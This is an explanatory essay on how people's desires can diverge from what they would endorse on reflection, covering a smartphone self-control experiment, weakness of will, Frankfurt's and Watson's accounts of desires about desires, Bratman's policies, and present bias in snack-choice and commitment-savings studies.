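# When people's desires differ from what they would endorse on reflection

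## What it means for a person's desires to diverge

People often want things they would rather not want, or make choices they later regret. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study these cases because many practical questions depend on what a person wants, and those questions have more than one answer when the person's desires conflict. A common approach is to go by what the person would endorse on reflection, meaning the desires or choices they would approve of after considering them. Theories differ on what this reflection must include, and the differences can lead to different conclusions about the same case.

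Suppose Ruth resolves on Sunday not to look at her phone between dinner and bed. On Tuesday evening she looks at it fourteen times, mostly to scroll through strangers' posts and occasionally to see whether a friend has written. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), more than half of the participants felt that they used their smartphones too much, and about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. About 42 percent wanted no change, so a long evening on the phone does not by itself show that a person's desires conflict.

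### Four sources of divergence

Ruth may be acting on a false belief. She picks up the phone because she thinks her brother has written when he hasn't, or because she expects a look to take one minute when it takes forty. She would stand by her desire to hear from him. Her mistake is in the belief that led her from that desire to the phone, so correct information would end the conflict. People do misjudge their own habits in this way. In the original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), participants in the control group repeatedly underestimated how long they would spend on six tempting apps over the following weeks, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. The average error was about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, which is far too small to explain the cuts that many of them wanted to make.

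Ruth may also scroll on impulse, even though she has every relevant fact and judges, with the phone in her hand, that she would do better to put it down. Philosophers traditionally call this weakness of will, or akrasia: acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) also presents Richard Holton's rival account, in which weakness of will is abandoning a resolution, an intention formed to resist inclinations one expects to feel later. Ruth's Sunday plan is such a resolution. The two accounts differ if she has persuaded herself by Tuesday that a quick look does no harm, because she then breaks her resolution without acting against her present judgement.

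Limits set in advance might curb impulsive behavior that more information would not, and the experiment supports this. Some participants received a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. They were not paid to use it, yet 78 percent set limits tight enough to constrain their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the feature lowered use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, and their economic model attributes 31 percent of use to such problems. That estimate is less certain than the 22-minute reduction because it depends on modelling assumptions such as linear demand. Both figures come from volunteers, whom the surveys guided through setting limits to match their stated ideals. The researchers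 expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

Ruth's wants may also have changed between Sunday and Tuesday. Perhaps she has joined a group conversation that she enjoys, and no longer cares much for quiet evenings. She has then changed her mind, and need not have been wrong either before or after. Sometimes the behaviour itself produces the change. In another arm of the experiment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is general, and that preferences shape behaviour but behaviour also often comes first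 and produces new preferences. A more puzzling kind of change is the time-inconsistent preference, which reverses as the dates of two options approach even though the person learns nothing new. Someone who always chooses quiet for next week but always chooses the phone for tonight has a preference of this sort, though to them it may feel just like impulse.

Finally, Ruth may have no settled preference. She has never weighed quiet evenings against the company of friends online, and she leans one way on Sunday and the other on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* separates three forms of incompleteness. Some gaps would close in exactly one way if the person observed or reflected more, and only in these cases is there a hidden ranking that an observer might discover. Other gaps could close in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Still others cannot close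 at all, typically because the person cannot compare the advantages of the two options on a common scale.

Philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether impulse is really separate from false belief. Socrates denied that anyone acts against what they judge best, which would make every case like Ruth's one of ignorance. Plato seems to have moved away from that position. In Book IV of the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), a man named Leontius notices corpses lying at the place of execution outside Athens. He is disgusted but also wants to look. He resists for a while and covers his head, but desire overpowers him, and he runs up to the bodies and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill. Plato argues that one thing cannot, with the same part of itself, act in opposite ways about the same object at the same time, so the anger and the appetite must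 belong to different parts of the soul. *Agency in Plato's Republic* counts the story as the dialogue's strongest specific evidence for action against one's own judgement. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view contradicts the observed facts, because the incontinent man knows that what he does is bad and does it out of passion. But Aristotle then concedes much of Socrates' point. He says a man in the grip of passion has his knowledge only as a sleeper or a drunkard has it, and can recite the right words as an actor does. On this account, passion overcomes his grasp of the particular case in front of him but leaves his general knowledge intact.

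### Desire, preference and utility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes mere tics. Without it, a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter, and Ruth would count as desiring to check her phone whenever she reached for it out of sheer habit. On competing theories, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case, or for it to appear good, or for one's attention to keep returning to considerations in its favour. These features usually occur together, but they may not for Ruth. She is disposed to open the feed, but she may get little pleasure from it, and it may not seem good to her in any way. The action-based theory still implies that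 she wants to scroll, but it is less clear whether she does on the other theories.

A desire has a single object, whereas a preference compares alternatives. Ruth can desire both a novel and her phone, and her preference is how she ranks the two. In the usual notation, A ≻ B means a person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ∼ B holds. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

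A utility function, U, represents such a ranking by giving each option a number, so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B, and U(A) = U(B) exactly when she is indifferent. If Ruth prefers the novel to the phone and the phone to tidying the kitchen, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 90, 7 and 1, because only the order matters at this stage. A utility function can represent only complete preferences, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If Ruth neither prefers the novel to a call with her mother, nor prefers the call to the novel, nor is indifferent, no assignment of numbers can represent her preferences. An economist who writes down a utility function for her therefore assumes that her preferences are complete, which rules out one of the four sources of divergence.

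### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers have two main ways of finding out what someone prefers. They can ask, which gives a stated preference, or they can observe choices and infer a revealed preference, using some assumptions about how the person chooses. Ruth's fourteen looks reveal a preference for the phone over a quiet evening only if we assume that she knew the relevant facts and chose what she ranked highest. That assumption fails for two of the four sources, false belief and impulse.

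A person's choices can also conflict. Participants in the phone experiment spent more time on the apps than they thought ideal, which suggests that they wanted the time. On average they also gave up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to a feature that would cut them off, which suggests that they did not. They gave something up in both cases, so an observer who treats one choice as the true preference and the other as a lapse needs a reason beyond the choices themselves. Companies mostly ignore this difficulty. Franklin and colleagues note that designers of recommender systems, the software that selects what a user sees next, have largely given up on users' own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. This makes sense for a platform that wants to predict Ruth's next tap, but she may have resolved not to make that tap.

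People can state a preference without having reflected on it, so acting against it is not necessarily a lapse. They also sometimes claim to have more virtuous preferences than they do. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that someone who says "I know I really ought to" may mean only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Hare's use of this point to explain away weakness of will, but accepts that people sometimes pay lip service to standards they do not hold. Ruth's Sunday resolution could be lip service too, just something people say about phones.

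People also form their answers on the spot. The wording of a question can influence the reply, and Franklin and colleagues point out that when preferences conflict, people often settle the conflict differently depending on their circumstances, their company and how someone presents the issue. In the opening survey of the phone experiment, nearly a quarter of respondents expressed interest in setting time limits on their apps. Allcott and colleagues report that when the researchers later offered the feature and walked people through it, 89 percent of those with access used it. The opening survey may have missed a wish that most participants already had, or the guided procedure may have helped create it. We can't tell which from the two figures alone, but most participants kept binding limits for weeks, so they probably weren't just being polite.

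### Four meanings of "endorsed on reflection"

If neither Ruth's words nor her choices settle what she wants, the natural next step is to ask what she would endorse on reflection. "Endorse on reflection" has at least four meanings, and each has its own body of theory.

"What a person would endorse on reflection" can mean what she now wants to want, as shown by her second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have certain desires. It can mean what she judges at a calmer time, away from the temptation. It can mean what she would want if she were fully informed, which is the standard used in full-information accounts of a person's good. Or it can mean what survives when she adjusts her particular judgements and general principles until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

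A few more details about Ruth show how the four differ. She is glad that she wants to hear from her friends and ashamed of wanting the feeds. Her Sunday rule had no exceptions. She doesn't know that her brother will send an urgent message at nine on Tuesday. She accepts the rule but also believes it would be wrong to ignore a friend in trouble.

| Meaning | What decides the matter | Verdict on Tuesday evening |
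|---|---|---|
| What I now want to want | Her present attitude to her own urges | Looking for friends' messages is fine; scrolling the feeds is not |
| What I judge at a calmer time | Her judgement on Sunday | No looks at all |
| What I would want if fully informed | Facts she does not have, such as her brother's message | One look, at nine |
| What survives when judgements and principles fit | Her rule, revised to allow for friends in trouble | Urgent calls ring through; everything else waits until morning |

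The scrolling, which made up most of the evening, fails all four standards. They give different results for the other looks because each relies on something the others leave out. The calmer-time standard, for instance, cannot correct a mistake made calmly. Holton's own example is a person who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. When he gets thirsty and drinks, he breaks his resolution, but keeping it would have been far more foolish.

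Many writers combine several of these conditions and define a person's idealised preferences as those she would have with rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. Franklin and colleagues object that this list itself expresses preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, which not everyone shares. Some people think they are most themselves when their emotions run high, and for them a calm moment is the wrong time to ask what they want. Franklin and colleagues add that, even for people who accept the list, a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Ruth greatly enjoys her phone and only faintly wishes she cared less about it, that wish should not take priority merely because it is about another preference.

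## The unwilling addict: desires about one's own desires

Ruth is glad that she wants to hear from her friends and ashamed that she wants the feeds. Attitudes like these seem to show which desires are really hers, and the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of why. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), he argues that persons differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires they act on. He doubts that having desires, making choices or even deliberating sets persons apart, since some animals appear to do all three.

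### From desires to second-order volitions

Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. He uses "want" broadly, so a man can want a drink while feeling no craving, believing that he doesn't want one, or strongly preferring to do something else. Many such desires never lead to action, and Frankfurt reserves "will" for the first-order desire that does move a person to act, or would move him if he acted. A person's will can therefore differ from his intention. Someone who firmly intends to stay sober may drink anyway because his desire to drink is stronger, and that desire is then his will.

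Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, with a doctor who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. He therefore wants to feel some real inclination to take it, not just the sensations that go with craving. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he can't, in case he succeeds in acquiring the craving. If someone gave him the drug now, it might satisfy no desire of his.

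A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one to act. The doctor has no such volition in favour of the drug, because he wants to feel the craving without wanting it to move him to act. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. This man must already have some desire to concentrate, since a desire he lacked could not move him. (Frankfurt allows that there may be odd exceptions, such as an admirer who wants his will to match his hero's without knowing what the hero wants.) The man's second-order volition is satisfied only if the desire to concentrate is what gets him to work, and not if he works purely out of fear of his employer.

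The distinction matters to anyone who tries to learn what people endorse by asking them. A doctor and an addict who loved his addiction could both truthfully answer yes to "Do you want to want this drug?", although only the addict wants to take it.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same physical addiction, all of whom inevitably give in to their cravings. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He has conflicting first-order desires to take the drug and to refrain from taking it. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt argues that the man identifies himself with one desire and withdraws from the other by forming this volition. Although both desires are literally his, he can sensibly say that the force behind his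 drug-taking is not his own, and that he takes the drug against his will.

Frankfurt uses "wanton" for any creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, which includes animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton may still reason well. The wanton addict can plan carefully how to get his drug, and he may even have the same two conflicting desires as the unwilling addict. But he has no preference about which of them he acts on, so he acts on whichever is stronger.

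The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt defines free will as being free to have the will one wants, and he denies that this man has it, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But because the man also wants the craving to move him, Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, even though he could not have had a different will. The unwilling addict also lacks free will and is troubled by this, while the wanton is never troubled by the question because he has no view about what his will should be.

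Someone who saw only the drug-taking could not tell these men apart. On Frankfurt's theory, the difference that matters is which desire each man wants to act on. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, the willing addict wants to act on his desire for the drug, and the wanton has no preference about which desire he acts on.

This kind of endorsement requires very little reflection. Frankfurt says in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and on a moral basis or any other. They may also follow them without a struggle, as some people are simply kind when they want to be. This worried later philosophers. David Lewis appealed to what people would desire to desire under better conditions, and Nomy Arpaly argued that the desire a person disowns is sometimes the better one.

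### Watson's objection

Franklin and colleagues, discussed above, warned against letting a weak wish about one's desires automatically override a strong first-order desire. Watson had already raised a more basic doubt in *Free Agency* (1975), asking why a desire should have any special authority just because it is about another desire.

Suppose the unwilling addict wishes his craving would lose. That wish is also a desire, and he may not care whether it prevails, any more than the wanton cares which of his first-order desires prevails. It may only be left over from a lecture he heard at school. In that case, as Watson argues, adding the wish merely increases the number of competing desires from two to three. We could require that the addict also want to have this wish and want it to prevail, but that would be a third-order desire, and he might not care about that one either. The same problem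 arises at every level, so the hierarchy alone never explains why any desire is more his own than the others.

Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought the series could also end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone identifies himself decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If the man who wants to concentrate on his work has no reservations about it, he can dismiss the question of whether he wants to want to want this, because he has already decided that there is nothing more to ask.

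Watson finds this reply inadequate on either reading. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider higher orders, the stopping point is arbitrary after all. If it is something more, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy, makes a desire the person's own. A person can commit himself directly to a course of action, such as entering a clinic, without first forming a desire about his desires. Norris (2010) similarly argues in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person* that Frankfurt stops the regress by treating some commitments as final, but never explains why these should override other desires.

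Watson accepts that people have second-order volitions and that these often reveal something important, but he thinks Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their existing desires they prefer, and the answer may be something they had never wanted before. An addict might learn of a treatment programme, judge it worth trying, and only then want to enter it. He will probably also want that new desire to win out over his craving, but because he thinks the treatment worthwhile. The second-order volition is important because it is a sign of what he values.

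### Valuing and desiring

Watson takes the distinction between valuing and desiring from Plato and explains it by contrasting Plato with David Hume. On Hume's view, reason works out what is true and how to get what one wants, but it does not supply the wants. Plato holds that judging something good is itself a source of motivation. Watson illustrates the difference with a standard model of decision-making, in which an agent assigns each possible outcome a number for its desirability and then uses the probabilities to work out which action has the best prospects. On Hume's view, reason can only do the calculation, while on Plato's it also sets the numbers.

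Other desires come from appetite and emotion, and they arise whether or not the person thinks their objects are good. In Watson's starkest examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any value in the drowning or the injury, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh.

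Lasting desires can be like this too. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compares him with a man who chooses celibacy because he thinks it will give him the most fulfilling life. The celibate thinks he is giving up something good for something better, while the other man sees no loss in abstaining because he doesn't count his desires as even a weak reason for sex. Watson concedes that people may rarely want something they don't value at all. More often, a person values a thing somewhat but wants it far more strongly than she values it. Ruth, for example, might see some good in reading strangers' posts for ten minutes and still want a second hour of it as badly as the first.

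Whether a desire reflects a person's values depends on where it comes from, not on what it is a desire for. The same person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she thinks she should be better nourished. Guilt isn't a reliable sign of value either. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel a strong aversion to it after concluding that nothing justifies staying in his marriage. Watson classes this aversion with the appetites, as a desire that persists independently of the person's judgement. The same could be true of the wish our addict picked up at school, so a second-order desire can fail to represent what someone values.

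Watson claims only that what people have an appetite for can differ from what they value. He does not recommend a life without appetite. People value dining partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced both the hunger and the food. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson calls these her valuational system. Combined with her beliefs about the facts, they produce her judgement about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her to act. The two systems overlap a great deal, because something that never moved her in suitable circumstances would not be one of her values. She acts unfreely when her motives prevent her from doing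 what she most values.

Watson has a reason to stop at a person's values. She can reject any one of them, but only on the basis of others she still holds. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to reject anything. She could, however, regard all her desires, of whatever order, as things that merely happen to her. Watson's account therefore explains better than Frankfurt's original theory why some wants belong to a person more fully than others.

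But identifying a person's values is harder than defining them. Watson notes that some desires affect judgement while they last. A man who craves a drug may sincerely say that it is worth having, although he thinks the opposite before and after. The requirement of a cool moment is supposed to exclude such judgements, but it raises the same difficulty as Ruth's case, because some people think they see most clearly when their feelings are strong. Watson also admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent conception of the good life to consult.

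Another problem is that people don't always side with their own judgement of what is best. A climber may think she ought to give up climbing, yet carry on wholeheartedly because she loves it. She need not feel that her desire to climb is alien to her. Watson accepted a point like this in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), conceding that his first account had tied valuing too closely to judging something good.

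### Commitment and satisfaction

Frankfurt kept the hierarchy but stopped relying on it alone. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the ideas Frankfurt added to deal with the regress: decisive commitment, identification, wholeheartedness and satisfaction. These ideas amount to two rather different answers, which Rostbøll (2004) reconstructs in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*.

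In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt concedes that a desire does not have authority just because it is of a higher order. The person must also have made a decisive commitment to it, which he explains by comparison with checking a sum. Someone can check her calculation, then check the check, and in principle continue forever. She may stop and adopt the answer without reservation because she believes that no further accurate checking would change her mind. She could also stop out of boredom, but without that confidence. Stopping is not arbitrary when she has no remaining conflict or doubt.

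For Frankfurt, a commitment to a desire is decisive if the person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would lead him to reverse it. He adds that such a decision partly makes the person who he is. By deciding in favour of a desire, the person turns it from something that merely occurs in him into something he has by his own will. He can't choose his character freely, but he can take responsibility for the characteristics he finds in himself.

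This improves on the 1971 reply because it separates confidence from exhaustion. But the comparison with arithmetic also exposes a weakness. Rechecking a sum is useful because the sum has a right answer, and it is less clear what an addict could get right or wrong when he reviews his commitment to abstaining. If he is checking whether abstaining is worthwhile, his values settle the matter, as Watson said. If he is checking only whether he still feels committed, the review may show him only how stubborn he is. Rostbøll credits the philosopher Michael Bratman with a further objection, that people can make decisions they don't identify with. An addict might decide to quit and feel all along that the decision wasn't really his.

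Frankfurt later moved away from decisions. In *The Faintest Passion*, his 1991 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he says that a person is wholehearted when his higher-order attitudes do not conflict and he is satisfied with them. By satisfaction he means "simply having no interest in making changes", not feeling pleased or having judged that things are fine as they are. This definition ends the regress. If satisfaction were another desire or judgement, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that one too, but it is only the absence of any interest in change, so the question does not arise again.

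Satisfaction, however, can have the wrong causes. A man who has fought his addiction for twenty years may stop wanting to change because he is worn out, or because someone has drugged or manipulated him into contentment. Rostbøll argues that the satisfied person then comes very close to Frankfurt's own description of a wanton, since his satisfaction may be just something that happens to him. We need to know how the person came to be satisfied before we can call him free. Rostbøll also points out that Frankfurt's original definition of free will required that the person could have had a different will. Satisfaction does not require this. The willing addict, whose will was not free under the 1971 definition, would seem to pass the later test.

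### Bratman's policies

Bratman agrees with Frankfurt that a philosophy of action has to explain identification, but he explains it through how people reason and plan. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (Bratman, 1996), he proposes that a person identifies with a desire when he decides to treat it as giving him a reason for action, and does treat it that way.

Both addicts with second-order volitions must take their cravings into account when they plan a day. The willing addict treats his as a reason to take the drug, so he arranges his money and appointments around getting it. The unwilling addict sees his as a hazard. He walks home by a longer route to avoid his dealer, and perhaps asks a doctor for something to dull the craving. Watson had similarly observed that an unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant enough to give someone a reason to get rid of it, but that a cold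 shower might do that as well as giving in. Someone can therefore want relief from a craving while seeing nothing good in the drug.

In later work Bratman emphasises "self-governing policies", which are standing intentions about how much weight to give certain desires when deciding what to do. For instance, someone might have a policy of never counting a wish for revenge as a reason. Such a policy is at least partly about the person's own motives, so some hierarchy remains, but Bratman doesn't claim that the policy gets its authority from its position in the hierarchy. Policies help to unify a person's life over time by connecting what he resolves in January with what he does in June, and by letting him start projects that he could never finish if he reopened every question each morning. Bratman argues that an attitude with this role has a better claim to represent the person than a passing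 desire of any order. He also requires that the person be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it doesn't conflict with his other self-governing policies.

Bratman's account explains how the climber who judges that she ought to stop can still identify with her love of climbing, which the other accounts leave unclear. On his view, she identifies with it if she counts it as a reason and plans her year around it. His account also requires less of people than Watson's theory, since someone can have a policy about drink without a general conception of the good life.

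A weakness of Bratman's view is that people can keep policies after the reasons for them have gone. A man who decided after a painful divorce to give his wish for company no weight may still follow that policy, and none of his other policies may conflict with it. By Bratman's test, the policy represents his own standpoint, although he might drop it after one honest conversation. People need some policies to organise their lives, but it is less clear that this makes each particular policy an expression of what they care about.

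### When the conflict is at the second level

The unwilling addict has conflicting desires about taking the drug, but he knows which one he wants to act on. Other people are conflicted about that too. Augustine recalls in his *Confessions* that as a young man he prayed for chastity and continence, "but not yet". He wanted to act on a different desire, but he also wanted to keep acting on his present one for a while longer.

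Imagine a fourth addict who has used the drug for years with his closest friends. He wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does, because he can see that the drug is harming his health. He also wants his craving to determine what he does, because he suspects that without it he would be duller and a stranger to the people he loves. Unlike the doctor, he wants the craving to lead to action, but unlike the willing addict, he also wants it not to. What does he really want?

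Frankfurt's 1971 paper implies that there may be no answer. Someone who doesn't resolve a conflict among his second-order desires risks having no second-order volition, because he has no preference about which first-order desire should be his will. Frankfurt thinks a severe conflict of this kind either paralyses a person or leaves him watching helplessly while one of his desires takes effect. A third-order desire might break the tie, but Watson's objection would apply to it too.

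In the later accounts, what the fourth addict really wants depends on decisive commitment or on satisfaction. If it depends on commitment, he can settle it by making up his mind, and there is nothing to discover before he does. An interviewer who pressed him for a reply might then cause the commitment she reports. If it depends on satisfaction, making up his mind may not be enough, because he could announce that he was giving up the drug and remain just as divided. As Rostbøll explains Frankfurt's view, there is no truth about which side the addict identifies with until the division ends.

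Watson would ask the addict what he thinks worth doing, and this could reveal that the conflict is less evenly balanced than it feels. Perhaps he fears becoming dull because his friends have always said he would, and on reflection he finds no good reason for the fear. Then he values abstaining, however strongly he still wants both outcomes. But he may value both his friendships and his health and have no way to rank them. Watson accepts that people can have irresolvable conflicts of value and that a person's standpoint need not be fully determinate. He is even inclined to think that someone whose standpoint has split severely enough no longer has one.

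On Bratman's theory, an addict can count as siding with abstinence even when his feelings and values don't show which side he is on. It is enough that he has a settled policy of giving his craving no weight and follows it in making his plans, even if he still feels its pull and sometimes misses his old life. If he has two conflicting policies, or none, Bratman's theory gives no answer either. All these views therefore allow that a person may not really want either thing, but they differ on how deep the conflict must go before this is true.

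Frankfurt treats wholeheartedness as an ideal, which suggests that such a person has a problem he ought to fix. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, disputes this and argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. The fourth addict's ambivalence probably harms him, but it also reflects the fact that he has something to lose either way. A procedure that forced him to choose a side would record his wants more neatly but possibly less accurately.

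Someone who has decided which of his conflicting desires to endorse still has the ones he rejected, and they may still be his. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted over the years from what we can hold a person responsible for to what makes for a healthy mind. Scanlon thinks these are separate questions, and that a desire can belong to someone for one purpose even if he disowns it for another. He describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans. Knowing this, the husband always stops to consider them before he commits to anything. By Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's standards, he is fully committed to taking her feelings into account. Scanlon thinks his wife would appreciate the effort but could still reasonably wish that he didn't have to make it.

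## The snack chosen for next week: preferences that reverse with time

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and wants to abstain at the same time. Many people who abandon their plans never feel torn in this way. On Sunday they want only to spend Tuesday evening quietly, but when Tuesday comes they want only to be on their phones. This makes it harder to go by what they endorse on reflection, because they may reflect on both days and endorse something different each time.

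### One choice made twice

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later at a stated time of day. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten, a kind of coated peanut. A week later the researchers returned and asked each person which snack they wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. Many people felt they should take the snack they had first chosen, but the researchers told them they could have any snack they liked.

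The researchers visited either just after lunch, when most people would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. This gave four groups of 50. The shares choosing an unhealthy snack were roughly as follows.

| Appetite when choosing ahead | Appetite when eating | Unhealthy choice a week ahead | Unhealthy choice at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
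| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

Overall, about half of the participants chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 83 percent chose one at the time of eating. Of the roughly 100 people who had picked fruit, about 70 switched to something unhealthy. Only about five people switched the other way.

These figures reflect two effects. First, people's current hunger affected what they chose for a later time, when they might not be hungry. Among people who would be full when the snack arrived, 44 percent of those who were hungry while choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 percent of those who were full. Psychologists call this an empathy gap because people find it hard to imagine being in a different bodily state. It resembles false belief, since a person who predicted her appetite better would choose differently.

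But better predictions would not remove the other effect. The people in the first and last rows had about the same appetite on both occasions, so they could tell what they would want next week from what they wanted now. They still chose fruit more often for next week than for the present. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers feel the craving and know how strong it is, but they expect to show restraint later that they won't show now.

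The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, so some people were probably hungrier on one visit than on the other. But such chance differences should have produced switches in both directions, and nearly all the switches were towards unhealthy snacks. Some people may also have picked an apple to look sensible. This would explain the reversal only if they cared less about looking sensible a week later, when they again chose in front of a researcher.

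### Present bias

Economists usually explain such reversals by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Ordinary impatience would not produce them. Suppose someone multiplies the value of every benefit by 0.9 for each day she has to wait. Postponing two options by a week then reduces both values by the same proportion, so she still prefers the same one.

The most common model of present bias, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one more factor:

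U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person gets today, u₁ is what she gets tomorrow, and so on. The number δ represents ordinary impatience, like the 0.9 above. The number β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion. It therefore makes no difference when she compares two future days, but it matters once one of them becomes today. If β is 1, only ordinary impatience remains.

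Suppose Ruth's β is 1/2 and she does no other discounting, so δ is 1. Filling in a tax form tomorrow would take 6 units of effort and bring her 8 units of relief the day after. Today, both the effort and the relief are in the future, so the plan is worth 1/2 × (−6 + 8) = +1, and she decides to do it. Tomorrow, the effort is in the present and only the relief is discounted. The plan is then worth −6 + 1/2 × 8 = −2, so she backs out, even though she has learned nothing new about the form.

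In advance, Ruth approves of the task if the relief is worth more than 6. On the day, she does it only if half the relief is worth more than 6, so the relief must be worth more than 12. She therefore abandons only the plans whose relief is worth between 6 and 12. With a β of 0.9, this range would shrink to between 6 and about 6.7.

Choices between snacks can reverse in the same way. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a healthy option gives 25 units of utility when the person receives it and 200 in the next period, while an unhealthy one gives 100 in each period. If β is 1/2, the healthy option is worth 125 and the unhealthy one 150 when she can have them immediately. If she has to wait one period for either, they are worth 112.5 and 100, so she prefers the healthy one.

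Present bias is hard to detect from behaviour alone. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) explain in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that when someone abandons a plan, her actions don't reveal that she had one. An observer would see only that Ruth did not fill in the form. The model also allows for both naive planners, who expect to do tomorrow what they prefer today, and sophisticated planners, who foresee that they will change their minds and take this into account.

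Economists therefore look for people who restrict their own future choices, since a sophisticated planner has reason to. Ruth might promise today to pay a friend an amount worth 3 units to her if she hasn't done the form by tomorrow night. Tomorrow, doing it will still be worth −2, but backing out will cost her 3, so she will do it. A penalty worth only 1 unit would leave her worse off than no penalty, because she would back out anyway and have to pay. People who underestimate their present bias may choose penalties that are too small. *When Commitment Fails* studied a savings account in the Philippines whose clients set their own penalties for missing regular deposits. The account greatly increased bank savings on average, but savers who chose badly may still have lost out.

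### Who chooses to be bound

An earlier Philippine experiment offered a commitment with no penalty. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank and offered 710 of them a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. Of the 710 clients, 202 (about 28 percent) opened an account.

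The survey asked people whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and later whether they would rather have 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 percent were more patient in the second choice, as present bias predicts, while about 20 percent were less patient. Women who were more patient in the second choice were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, although the evidence for this difference is statistically weak. There was no clear difference among men. The opposite pattern, being less patient in the second choice, did not predict who would open an account, which suggests it was mostly noise.

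These results fit the idea that some savers knew about their present bias and wanted protection from it. But a locked account also keeps money from relatives, which may be why some people opened one. Ashraf and colleagues found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open one, which counts against the idea that women mainly wanted to keep money from their husbands. Most single women in the area lived with their extended families, though, so some may have been protecting their savings from other relatives.

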